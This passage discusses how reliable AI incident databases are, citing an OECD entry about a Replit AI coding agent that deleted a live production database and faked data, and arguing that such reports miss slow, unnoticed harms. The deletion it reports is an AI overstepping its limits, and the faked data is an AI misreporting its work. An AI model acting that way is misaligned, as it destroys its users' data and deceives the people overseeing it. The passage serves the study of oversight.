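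Incident databases also contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. Estimates based on such entries would understate how often people can undo an agent's mistakes.

Incident reports are poor evidence on whether oversight declines gradually or suddenly, because they overrepresent sudden harm. Most of these cases are deletions, which the data's owners noticed within hours. An agent that wrongly merged a few customer records every night could do more damage over a year and never appear in the news.
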